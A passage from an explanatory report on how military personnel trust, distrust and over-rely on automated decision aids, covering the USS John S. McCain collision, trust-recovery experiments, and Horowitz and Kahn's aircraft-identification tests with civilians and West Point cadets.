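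These commitments still allow AI to analyse warning data. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US nuclear forces, argued in autumn 2024 that advanced AI would improve deterrence. The American promise of 2022 does not specify what evidence the human must see. An officer who saw only an AI's conclusion could satisfy it, but she would have much less evidence than the officers of November 1979, who could look at the satellite data themselves. Everyone who launched in Tao's experiment was a human in the loop. Tao proposes temporarily banning models that nobody can explain from nuclear decision support. If states use several AI advisers, he recommends training them differently and keeping each from seeing the others' output, since they might otherwise all agree only because they share a fault.

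## Past software failures: the USS John S. McCain and experiments on visible errors

The American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. For months the ship's new steering software had reported faults, most of them false alarms, and the captain had got used to running it in a backup mode with fewer automated functions. That mode lacked a safeguard, and a sailor accidentally took over the steering in one of the world's busiest shipping lanes.

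A steering console carries out orders and doesn't recommend any, so it isn't a decision aid, and the *McCain* case doesn't show how often officers follow bad advice. The ship's fault alerts were more like the warnings a command staff receives, since the crew had to decide whether each one was real. The case also shows what people may rely on instead when they lose confidence in software.

### Months of false steering alarms

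The Integrated Bridge and Navigation System put the ship's steering and speed controls on touch screens and combined them with radar and digital charts. As few as three sailors could run the bridge with it. In a 2019 investigation of the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, Miller, Rose and colleagues report that the *McCain* received the system in 2016 and soon had trouble with it. Technicians who came aboard in January 2017 could not reproduce one of the system's crashes, but told the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, that the "potential for these types of failures is inherent". By March his engineers were calling the system "unstable". In August alone it issued alerts on 63 occasions, mostly about the steering.

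The crew fixed most of these problems quickly, usually by rebooting. They had no technician with specialised training, because their superiors had waived the requirement. The ship was on its way to Singapore, where programmers were waiting to examine the system.

In the normal, computer-assisted mode, two sailors had to act before steering could pass from one station to another. In backup manual mode, a sailor at any station could take control alone, so that the crew could still steer if an attack destroyed the bridge.

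| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 4:35 | After another false alarm, Sanchez orders backup manual mode |
| About 5:20 | He orders one sailor to steer and another to control the speed |
| 5:20:39 | The helmsman reports that he has lost steering |
| Next two minutes | One propeller slows, the other does not, and the ship turns left |
| 5:23:01 | The station at the stern takes control, then loses it to the bridge |
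| 5:23:27 | The stern station regains control |
| 5:23:58 | Collision |

Sanchez divided the work because the helmsman, who had steered the ship alone only six times, was struggling to steer and control the speed at once. During the change, somebody moved the steering to the neighbouring console along with part of the speed control. The helmsman turned his wheel and nothing happened. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found no malfunction in the steering. In findings that PassageMaker reproduces in full, it also judged that pressing an override button on the console would probably have prevented the collision, but the helmsman thought the button would send control to the stern.

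### Whether distrust contributed

The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) gives the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight, which left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. It lists steering in backup manual mode as a contributing factor. Distrust of the software therefore contributed to the accident only if it was the reason the crew used that mode.

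Miller and colleagues write that Sanchez had lost faith in the system after months of false alarms, and that he ordered backup mode within about a minute of the last one. But according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019), Sanchez did not name the faults as a factor when investigators asked him. He said backup mode gave a "more direct form of communication" with the steering, that his crew was more comfortable with it, and that other captains also preferred it in certain situations. Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a digest of the official reports, adds that backup manual was the ship's typical setting.

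Sanchez also told investigators that the crew had been comfortable in this mode since the sea trials after installation. If he remembered correctly, he preferred it before most of the faults occurred. He had found some of the automated functions hard to understand during those trials, so unfamiliarity may have started the habit, and the later alarms may have given him no reason to drop it. That seems the most likely explanation, but it relies on the captain's own account, given after an accident for which the Navy would prosecute him.

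Earlier faults may also have drawn the crew's attention away from the propellers. The ship swung left because the sailor controlling the speed had unknowingly slowed only one of them. The instruments showed the rudders pointing straight ahead. Soule notes that nobody noticed the mismatch between the propellers for over a minute, although displays of it were probably visible from almost anywhere on the bridge. Sanchez and his second-in-command concentrated on the steering, which had often given trouble before. But the helmsman's wheel really had stopped working, so a crew whose console had never been faulty might also have concentrated on the steering.

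The Navy concluded that the collision resulted mainly from "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance" (USNI News, *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report*, 2017). Overconfidence can coexist with distrust of automation. In the plant experiments that Lee and See reviewed, operators chose manual control when they trusted themselves more than the automation. The *McCain*'s crew had little basis for trusting themselves. The petty officer who trained the sailors had received at most an hour of instruction, and ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* found that the Navy's manual did not fully describe how to divide steering and speed between two stations in backup mode.

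"Manual" was also a misleading name, because the crew still steered through the same consoles, using a part of the software they understood no better than the one they had left. A headquarters could make a similar mistake by switching off a targeting aid and returning to a paper procedure that nobody has practised for two years. Whether that is safer depends on how well the staff can carry out the old procedure, as well as on how bad the software is.

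### Why known faults stay in military software

Captains and technicians knew about many of the console's problems. In 2014 the Navy discovered that one component malfunctioned when it tracked more than 150 ships, and told sailors to delete some ships before the total got that high. Technicians sometimes disabled the touch screen so that accidental taps wouldn't move the rudder. Yet according to Miller and colleagues, a Navy database for tracking problems in major ship systems had no report mentioning the console until 2018, the year after the collision.

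Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* attributes such delays to how armed forces buy software. They typically use a "waterfall" process, the rigid sequence that Hawley, the Army psychologist, criticised in Patriot's development. Operators try the product near the end, when changing its basic design is expensive. Ding cites an estimate from military aviation that 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions are made at the concept stage, before any operator has used the product.

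Hawley told Ding that an early version of Patriot's controls was so sensitive that "an insect could land on it" and change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it issued the controls anyway. Testers also found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the error or taught operators about it, and it later killed the Tornado's crew. Specialists had written a patch for the Patriot clock error before the attack at Dhahran but had not made it a priority, because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

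The Navy's own experts on designing equipment for people had no part in modernising the *McCain*'s controls. When the Navy surveyed crews after the collision, they "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical controls to touch screens, which the Navy could have learned by asking them ten years earlier.

Ding's contrasting case is Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit whose planning tool scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The tool began to fail as the number of flights grew, and the developers, who were in contact with its users, fixed it within 12 hours. Ding admits that this was one mission, and that a mistake in a weapon system would have different consequences. Three accidents and one success can show how slow feedback leads to an accident but not how often, because many systems built with slow feedback have presumably worked well enough that nobody studied them.

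A user who distrusts an unrepaired system may be right to do so. But a sailor who learns to work around a fault by rebooting the console may never report it, and her replacement may learn to reboot the console without learning what is wrong.

### Trust after a visible error

In *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (1992), John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated juice pasteurisation plant. Participants could control its pumps and heater by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and they rated their trust after each run. The researchers made a pump faulty on some runs. Trust fell when the fault appeared and recovered over several runs after it was gone. To predict a person's trust, Lee and Moray needed to know about the previous run as well as the current one, so trust had a kind of inertia. Participants got new evidence every few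 minutes, but an officer whose aid fails may not use it in earnest again for months.

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues used a more military task in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003). Students briefly viewed slides of the terrain around Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma, and judged whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated detector gave its own answer. In one version it made about half as many errors as the student, and in another about twice as many.

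Students expected the detector to be good before they saw it work. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even the better version, although following it would have improved their results. The researchers then told some students why the detector might err, for instance because shadows and foliage can resemble a human shape. These students trusted and relied on it more, even when it made twice as many errors as they did. The explanation was true, but it did not include how often the detector was wrong. An officer who hears a convincing explanation of a recent failure should still ask for the error rate.

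Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave this pattern its usual name in their 2015 paper *Algorithm Aversion*. In five experiments, participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would do or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts, some made forecasts themselves or saw another person's, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's, which in some experiments were their own.

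People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. In the airline task, the human forecasts had nearly twice the model's average error. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made mistakes of the same size. However, they had to commit to one forecaster for a whole series of forecasts, whereas an officer can usually follow an aid on one contact and overrule it on the next. In a 2018 follow-up, the same researchers found that people were much more likely to choose an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

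In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands tested whether people do better with an automated aid when they know its error rate. Their 24 participants played soldiers deciding whether to shoot. A device on the rifle queried the target's transponder and showed either "friend" or "unknown". "Unknown" was ambiguous because a friendly soldier with a broken transponder would also produce it.

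The "unknown" reading was reliable 67 percent of the time in one condition and 80 percent in another. If "unknown" is taken to mean "enemy", the odds that it is correct are about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, so a soldier should be more willing to fire in the second condition. Participants adjusted their willingness to fire more appropriately when the researchers disclosed the reliability figure than when they had to work it out from experience. Belief about the aid's reliability did not by itself correlate with reliance, but trust correlated with both. The result supports printing error rates on military aids when they are known, but in a real battle the share of unknown contacts who are friendly varies from place to place.

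### Errors on easy and hard tasks

In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (2006), Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson had participants search for targets with an aid that failed either on trials a person would find easy or only on difficult ones. Participants who saw errors on easy trials trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed it. They also performed worse overall.

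A person who fails at an easy task will usually fail at a harder version of it. A recruit who can't recognise a tank in an open field will not find one under a net. Software can fail at the easy task and still do well at the harder one. A classifier might label a haystack as a tank because its training pictures contained no haystacks, yet find netted tanks that an experienced analyst misses. An officer who ignores its next alert from the woods because of the haystack error is applying a rule that has worked with human colleagues but may not work for the classifier.

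An error on an easy picture still shows that the aid lacks a kind of knowledge that everyone in the room has, and the officer can't tell what else depends on that knowledge. She would need to see the aid's results on easy and hard pictures separately, but military buyers often get a single accuracy figure.

### False alarms, misses and the cry-wolf effect

An aid can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong or stay silent when something is. Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher, proposed that these two errors affect different behaviour. After false alarms, people become slower or less willing to act on an alarm. After misses, they stop relying on the aid's silence and spend more time watching the raw data. A radar operator might therefore ignore an aid's alarms but trust its silence completely, or do the reverse, and asking her how much she trusts the aid would not reveal which.

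In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley describe an experiment in which 32 students tracked a moving target while an imperfect aid monitored a system for them. An aid prone to misses seemed to affect only how students responded to its silence. An aid prone to false alarms affected how they responded to both alarms and silence, and it harmed performance more. Madhavan and colleagues, by contrast, found that misses and false alarms on easy trials had similar effects.

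Lowering a warning system's alarm threshold catches more missiles but produces more false alarms. Because attacks are so rare, false alarms can greatly outnumber true ones, as in the earlier Patriot calculation. A designer who counts only missed missiles will set the threshold low, but some of the benefit disappears if crews then respond late to a true alarm.

Researchers disagree about how much people slow down after false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornado warnings and found more deaths and injuries in areas with a higher recent rate of false alarms, after allowing for other differences. They did not observe whether the people who died had ignored a warning. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people used advice from an aid to decide whether to salt a town's roads. Both very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, and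 a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference.

The best counter-evidence comes from professionals at work. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts of possible mid-air collisions at American air traffic control centres. About 45 percent of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers had often seen the problem and redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded.

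Those controllers could watch the traffic themselves, so they could tell which alerts to ignore. The officers who compared NORAD's faulty displays with sensor data also had evidence besides the alarm. A cry-wolf effect is probably more dangerous when the alarm is the only evidence, as it nearly was for Petrov.

The *McCain* case does not fit the simple version of the effect well. After dozens of alerts in three weeks, mostly about the steering, the crew might have ignored another, but the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review* (2017) describes sailors quickly manning the emergency steering station when the helmsman called out. A person reporting that his wheel does not work may be harder to ignore than an alert on a screen. Ding reports that sailors in the Navy's investigation said they ignored the system's fault notifications, but they blamed displays that were hard to interpret.

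Fields (2001), in *The Effect of External Safeguards on Human-Information System Trust*, studied failures caused by an enemy. In two simulated command experiments for an Air Force master's thesis, attacks on the information system did not affect how far people acted on its information. This result is hard to interpret, since corrupted data can only reduce people's trust if they notice the corruption. Believing in outside safeguards against such attacks made people rely on the system less, the opposite of what Fields had predicted. Perhaps the mention of safeguards reminded them of the threat.

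### How distrust spreads between systems

In *System-Wide versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids* (2010), David Keller and Stephen Rice studied how people treat a reliable aid when they also use an unreliable one. Participants in a simulated flight tracked a target while monitoring several gauges, each with its own automated aid. Some aids were perfect and others made errors. Participants treated the perfect aids much as they treated the unreliable ones, which suggests that they didn't judge each aid on its own record.

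Distrust did not spread in this way in the plant studies that Lee and See reviewed, perhaps because operators dealt with each controller as a separate machine. Keller and Rice's participants had to watch several similar gauges at once while doing another task, which may have left them too little attention to judge each aid separately.

An error in one program is a reason to distrust another if the two share a sensor, a developer or training data, because they may also share a fault. Distrust is less reasonable when they share only a screen. The *McCain*'s console put steering, speed, radar and charts into one system under one name, and Sanchez's engineers described that whole system as unstable. Users could judge military software as a whole in the same way if it offers many functions through a single chat window. An officer who sees it report a road that doesn't exist may stop using it to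 find radar sites, even if a different and much better model does that job. Good results on maps could also lead officers to trust its target identification more than they should.

### How many successes make up for a failure

A simple model shows why recovery can be slow. Let *s* be the number of times an officer has seen an aid succeed, *f* the number of times she has seen it fail, and *w* the weight she gives a failure compared with a success. Then

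trust = (*s* + 1) ÷ (*s* + *w* × *f* + 2)

Her trust starts at 0.5 because of the added 1 and 2. After ten successes, it is 11 ÷ 12, or about 0.92. Then the aid fails once. The weights below are invented.

| Weight of a failure | Trust after the failure | Further successes needed to return to 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 33 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 55 |

With a weight of 1, the formula is a standard statistical estimate of the chance that the aid will succeed next time. Even this fair-minded officer needs eleven more successes to regain her earlier level of trust. Trust can therefore recover slowly without an irrational bias against machines. To demonstrate over-reaction, a researcher has to show that trust fell further, or stayed low longer, than the evidence justified.

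If a failure counts three times as much as a success, she needs 33 successes to regain her earlier trust. That might take an hour in a laboratory but several years of annual exercises. She may also never see those successes if she consults the aid only while her trust is above 0.8. With a weight of 3, one failure lowers her trust to 0.73, so she stops using the aid and learns nothing more about it, whereas with a weight of 1 she keeps using it and her trust recovers.

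A failure lowers trust less when the aid has a longer record of success. After 100 successes, one failure with a weight of 3 lowers trust only from 0.99 to 0.96. Bahner and colleagues' results suggest using planted failures in training, but trust is easiest to destroy on the first morning, when trainees have seen the aid succeed only a few times.

The formula gives an old failure the same weight as a recent one, and a misread haystack the same weight as a misread smudge. The experiments contradict both assumptions. The formula also assumes that the software stays the same. After a major update, it is unclear how many of the ten successes, or of the failures, the officer should still count.

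### Repairing trust

Most research on repairing trust studies what designers can make a machine do after an error. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had people work with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes and then apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. They report that no strategy fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, and that denial worked worst. The limited effect of these strategies is perhaps reassuring, because an apology gives an officer no evidence that the next target label will be right.

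The Navy tried to fix both the console and the training. It sent every destroyer instructions about the risk of transferring control by accident, and later made captains certify that their crews could transfer control properly. It also decided to return to physical throttles and to install them on existing destroyers over a period of years. One instruction required captains to divide steering and speed between two sailors, as Sanchez had done. The NTSB asked the Navy to keep these ships in computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, which meant captains would rely more on automation that some of them had avoided. It is unknown whether they came to trust it. The Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* later reviewed four reported losses of steering and found that none involved a failure of the steering hardware. It advised crews to learn to tell a real loss from a perceived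 one.

A failure may also change people's behaviour less than their opinion of a system. Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a meeting room and then filled the corridor with artificial smoke. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), they report that all 26 participants followed the robot in the apparent emergency, although half had seen it navigate badly minutes before. The participants may have assumed that a robot in a burning building had been put there for a purpose. Even a doubtful guide can seem better than none to someone without a plan, and a commander with a minute to decide may be in that position.

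Language models add a difficulty because they can sound as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues had people bet on whether a language system's answers were correct after seeing the system's stated confidence. A few confidently wrong answers were enough to damage trust and betting performance, and neither recovered easily. People were more forgiving when the system was right but unsure, although the effect on their winnings was equivalent.

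Expressing doubt can help people judge an AI's answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, along with answers they believed came from an AI search engine. When the answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right overall. This approach depends on the model expressing doubt where it is more likely to be wrong. If it hedged every sentence of an intelligence report, readers would learn to ignore the hedges.

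People also have to guess from a few answers what else a model can do. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 such guesses across 79 tasks for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They found that where mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes elsewhere had led them to trust it too much. The models they tested are now old, but the problem comes from how people generalise, so better models won't necessarily fix it.

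### Failures people have only heard about

In nearly all of these experiments, people watched the aid fail. Commanders often learn of a failure from a report, a colleague or the news, and there is little research on how that affects their trust. Sanchez and two other captains had discussed the console and agreed that its automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. Their opinions may have influenced him as much as his own alarms did, but no investigator could separate the two influences.

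The few relevant findings are mixed. The rumour described in Lee and See's review influenced people despite their own experience of the alarms, but the warning in Bahner and colleagues' study had less effect than a failure people experienced themselves. Neither study tested whether news of a failure in one military system changes how officers use another.

Researchers could test this without much difficulty by giving two groups of officers the same new aid, telling one group beforehand about a fatal error by a different company's product, and comparing how often each group followed right and wrong advice. They could also vary whether the story included the number of times the other product had worked. Stories about failures usually leave that number out, because a targeting program doesn't make the news when it labels a lorry correctly. An officer who relies on such stories therefore learns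 *f* in the formula above but has to guess *s*.

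## Unfamiliar systems: a target identification test with civilians and cadets

An officer using a system for the first time has never seen it succeed or fail, so *s* and *f* in the trust formula are both zero, which gives a trust level of 0.5. But people rarely start at that value. They have heard descriptions of the system and used other machines, and either can lead them to expect too much or too little of it.

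### Three stages of trust

Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that trust in a new technology tends to pass through three stages. At first, hype leads people to overestimate what the technology can do. When it disappoints them, they trust it too little, even as it improves. Finally, the technology matures, and people trust it again and become overconfident in a more lasting way. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an early version of this idea.

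The middle stage is a "trust gap". *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) uses this term for cases where people do not trust a machine to do a person's work even though it outperforms people in tests. The term overlaps with algorithm aversion but also covers armed forces that refuse to deploy a good machine.

Horowitz takes one example from the American Civil War. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature technology when the war began, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders their soldiers knew. The delay in adopting the newer rifles probably hurt the army's performance. The generals may have had reasons besides distrust, since soldiers with faster rifles use more ammunition.

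His other example is a survey by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia MacDonald, in which controllers who direct air strikes from the ground tended to prefer aircraft with a pilot on board to drones. Horowitz and colleagues explain that the controllers expected better work from a pilot with "skin in the game", although there was no evidence for this. Other military personnel dispute the finding and say that troops are learning to trust drones. The survey is also weak evidence about trust in software, because people fly drones too, just remotely.

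Horowitz and his co-authors have changed the order of the stages over the years.

| Source | At first | Later | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and colleagues, 2019 | Slow to trust | Trust too much | No third stage |
| Horowitz and Kahn, 2023 | Hype | Trust gap | Overconfidence |
| Horowitz, 2026 | Automation bias | Trust gap | Calibration |

If military staff end up overconfident in a system, it is most dangerous once everybody is used to it, whereas time and training will solve much of the problem if they end up well calibrated. Horowitz calls his 2026 model "notional", and none of the three versions uses data that track the same users from their first day with a system through years of use. He also points out that some technologies, such as DVD players, improved gradually without a period of hype.

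Patriot's history doesn't fully match any of these sequences. The US Army began by telling crews not to use automatic mode, became overconfident after the 1991 Gulf War, and added checks after the accidental shootdowns of 2003. These events prompted the later changes, so trust may depend more on what happens to a system than on how long people have had it.

### Trust before any experience

Horowitz and Kahn borrow a distinction between trust and confidence from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. For Luhmann, people trust somebody they know or share experiences with, but they have confidence in laws, norms and institutions. An airline passenger who has never met the pilot can still have confidence in the system that licenses pilots. Similarly, an officer may rely on an unfamiliar classifier because she has confidence in the people who wrote and tested it. Lee and See's broader definition of trust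 includes both attitudes.

This suggests that what an officer hears about testing should matter a lot when a system is new. Horowitz and Kahn also expected her general knowledge of AI to matter. They predicted that people who knew nothing would be wary of AI, those who knew a little would rely on it too much, and those who knew a lot would rely on it about as much as they should. This prediction draws on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject.

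### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Polling companies gave Horowitz and Kahn's test to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They could tell by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.

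Participants first practised on five pictures, with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. They then saw ten test pictures, five easier and five harder, each showing a partly hidden aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. After most answers, they received a recommendation from a "team member" and could keep or change their answer. In about one trial in nine, they received no recommendation and their first answer was final.

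The researchers randomly varied three things about the recommendation:

- whether it came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained
- whether it was right or wrong

Participants changed their answers after 23 percent of recommendations. Telling them that the adviser had been extensively tested raised this by less than two percentage points, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Participants' own skill mattered more. With AI advice, people who had got every practice picture wrong changed their answers more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who had got all five right.

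The description of the testing had little effect on people with a low opinion of AI in general, but people with a higher opinion of it switched noticeably more often when they heard that the algorithm had been tested extensively. If officers react the same way, good test results will mostly reassure those who already like AI and do little to increase sceptics' trust.

It is hard to say how much switching would have been right. On average, participants identified 2.65 of the five practice pictures correctly, and guessing would have given 2.5. The researchers also made right and wrong advice equally common, so the advice was no better than chance however they described the adviser. Someone who ignored every recommendation would on average have done at least as well as someone who followed them all. But participants didn't know this, and someone who is more or less guessing has a sensible reason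 to switch when an algorithm described as well tested gives a different answer.

### How reliance varied with AI background

Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's AI background from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.23. Two fifths of the score came from familiarity, such as following news about AI, and two fifths from experience, which included programming and knowingly using AI applications such as translation websites. The last fifth came from two quiz questions, which only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered fully correctly.

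The main result is a curve of how often people would switch when an AI advised them, estimated after adjusting for age, education and other differences.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19 percent | 29 percent | 22 percent |
| Knowledge | 22 percent | 25 percent | 16 percent |
| Experience | 20 percent | 25 percent | 18 percent |
| Overall background | 20 percent | 25 percent | 16 percent |

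Horowitz and Kahn interpret the low start as algorithm aversion, the peak as automation bias and the fall as better calibration. The differences are modest. Someone at the peak would change about one more answer in twenty than someone with no background.

The right-hand end of the curve is the least certain part. The researchers fitted an equation in which *B* is the background score:

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289 × *B* − 1.547 × *B*²

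An equation of this shape can rise and then fall, but it can't level off. This one peaks at a score of about 0.42 and gives the reported 16 percent only at a score of nearly 1. No participant scored above 0.9, where the equation gives about 19 percent, almost the same as for people with no background. The unadjusted averages do fall and then level off, but they peak much earlier, at a score of about 0.22. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so all the study's findings about knowledgeable people come from the remaining quarter, and those about experts come from very few participants.

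The switching rate also combines good decisions with bad ones, because it counts people who correct a mistake on the AI's advice as well as people who give up a right answer. Horowitz and Kahn therefore looked separately at whether switching helped. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. This is better evidence of calibration than the curve, because it shows people distinguishing good advice from bad.

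### West Point cadets take the same test

Horowitz and Kahn had used the general public partly because they saw no reason why military personnel would do this task differently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) checked that assumption in *What is Human in Judgment*. In May 2025 they gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

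The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, and were more likely to find it exciting but also more likely to think it dangerous. Civilians who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while cadets leaned slightly towards disagreeing. Yet the two groups' overall scores for trust in AI were almost identical, at 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for civilians, so a researcher who looked only at those scores would have expected the groups to behave alike.

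Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias with the easier pictures, in which participants could check the advice against the aircraft's visible features. They counted how often participants switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice, and how often they failed to switch when the AI was right.

| Easier trials with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 1,592 | 516 |
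| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0 percent) | 20 (3.9 percent) |
| Rejected right advice | 718 (45.1 percent) | 229 (44.4 percent) |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did, but the two groups rejected right advice at similar rates. The researchers had expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion, and concluded that whatever protected them from bad advice had not made them more willing to accept good advice.

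The paper also gives adjusted estimates of automation bias, which are about twice as high, at 18.2 percent for civilians and 8.3 percent for cadets. The adjusted estimates use only trials with wrong advice, while the 9.0 and 3.9 percent are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and automation bias could not occur. If the advice was wrong in half of those trials, civilians went wrong in 143 of about 796, or 18 percent, and cadets in 20 of about 258, or 8 percent. The adjusted estimates are more useful to a commander, who wants to know how often her staff will follow the software when it is wrong.

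### When keeping an answer counts as aversion

The same arithmetic makes the figures for algorithm aversion look implausibly high. If the advice was right in half of the trials, both civilians and cadets "rejected" it in about 90 percent of those trials.

This is probably because the count includes people who were right from the start. If a cadet correctly identifies an enemy aircraft, the AI agrees, and she keeps her answer, she seems to be counted as rejecting right advice because she didn't switch. Someone who identified every aircraft correctly would be counted as averse to algorithms in every trial where the advice was right. The paper describes an analysis limited to trials where the advice contradicted the first answer, but the number of trials is about twice what that would leave.

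This matters for the comparison because the cadets were much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice pictures right, compared with 52 percent for civilians, so they made fewer mistakes that correct advice could fix. If both groups were about as accurate in the easier trials as in practice, cadets accepted roughly half of the correct advice that contradicted them, and civilians roughly a fifth. These estimates are crude, since a small error in the assumed number of trials with correct advice would change them a lot. But they suggest that the cadets may have been less averse than the civilians, despite the nearly equal percentages.

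Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from other reasons for not switching, such as confidence in one's first answer. Researchers could separate these reasons by analysing only the trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, and asking those who kept their answer why they did.

### Whether training made the difference

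Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) attributes the result to training, but the researchers did not train anyone, and they write that they cannot prove training was the cause. Training is still a reasonable guess, because West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine".

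The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. ChatGPT came out in between, and by 2025 a typical student had probably seen a chatbot confidently give a wrong answer, even without taking a course on AI. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising a wing shape requires no knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. However, they also attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to the three years between the tests.

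Cadets were also unusual before they had any training, because they had chosen a military career and got into a selective academy. The course director emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course. Those who volunteered may have been more conscientious or more interested in AI than the others. The civilians came from nine countries, and the adjusted comparison did not control for nationality.

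The cadets' greater skill is perhaps the most serious alternative explanation. The civilians got only 52 percent of the practice pictures right, so they had little reason to prefer their own answers to anyone else's. Some may not have been trying, because the task had nothing to do with their lives, whereas cadets could expect to do something like it for real. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. But a score out of five is a rough measure of skill and a poor measure of effort, so the adjustment may have removed only part of the difference.

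The study found little evidence that knowing about AI protected the cadets. After the researchers controlled for which group a person belonged to, her AI background did not predict whether she would follow wrong advice. But they tested only for a straight-line relationship, so they would have missed a curve like the one Horowitz and Kahn reported. General military decision-making training could still have helped the cadets.

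It is also unclear how much the result has to do with AI. Cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, and the small difference was not statistically significant. They may have learned to rely on their own eyes, whoever was advising them. That is useful when the evidence is a clear picture of a wing, but less so when a classifier has detected something no person can see.

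Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the young civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of the "justified confidence" that West Point tries to teach. In the experiment, however, both advisers were wrong equally often. Paying attention to test results is a good habit if the results are honestly reported and come from conditions like those at hand, but it could also make cadets easier to mislead with a seller's claims about testing.

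The test measured only commission errors. Participants could revise an answer only if they received advice, so they had no chance to make an omission error, which means missing something because the aid was silent. This matters because training does not seem to affect both kinds of error equally. In Skitka's crew experiment, teaching students about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors.

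Horowitz's comments to Defense One were more cautious than the headline. He said the study suggests that training "could be effective", and that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". West Point could test directly whether training helps, and fairly simply, by choosing at random which cadets take a course on AI this term and which take it next term, then giving both groups the aircraft test between the two terms.

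### What officers say they would trust

Cadets have not yet commanded anyone. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied a more senior group, officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He wanted to know what influences their trust in AI that supports strategic decisions, such as those in an escalating crisis.

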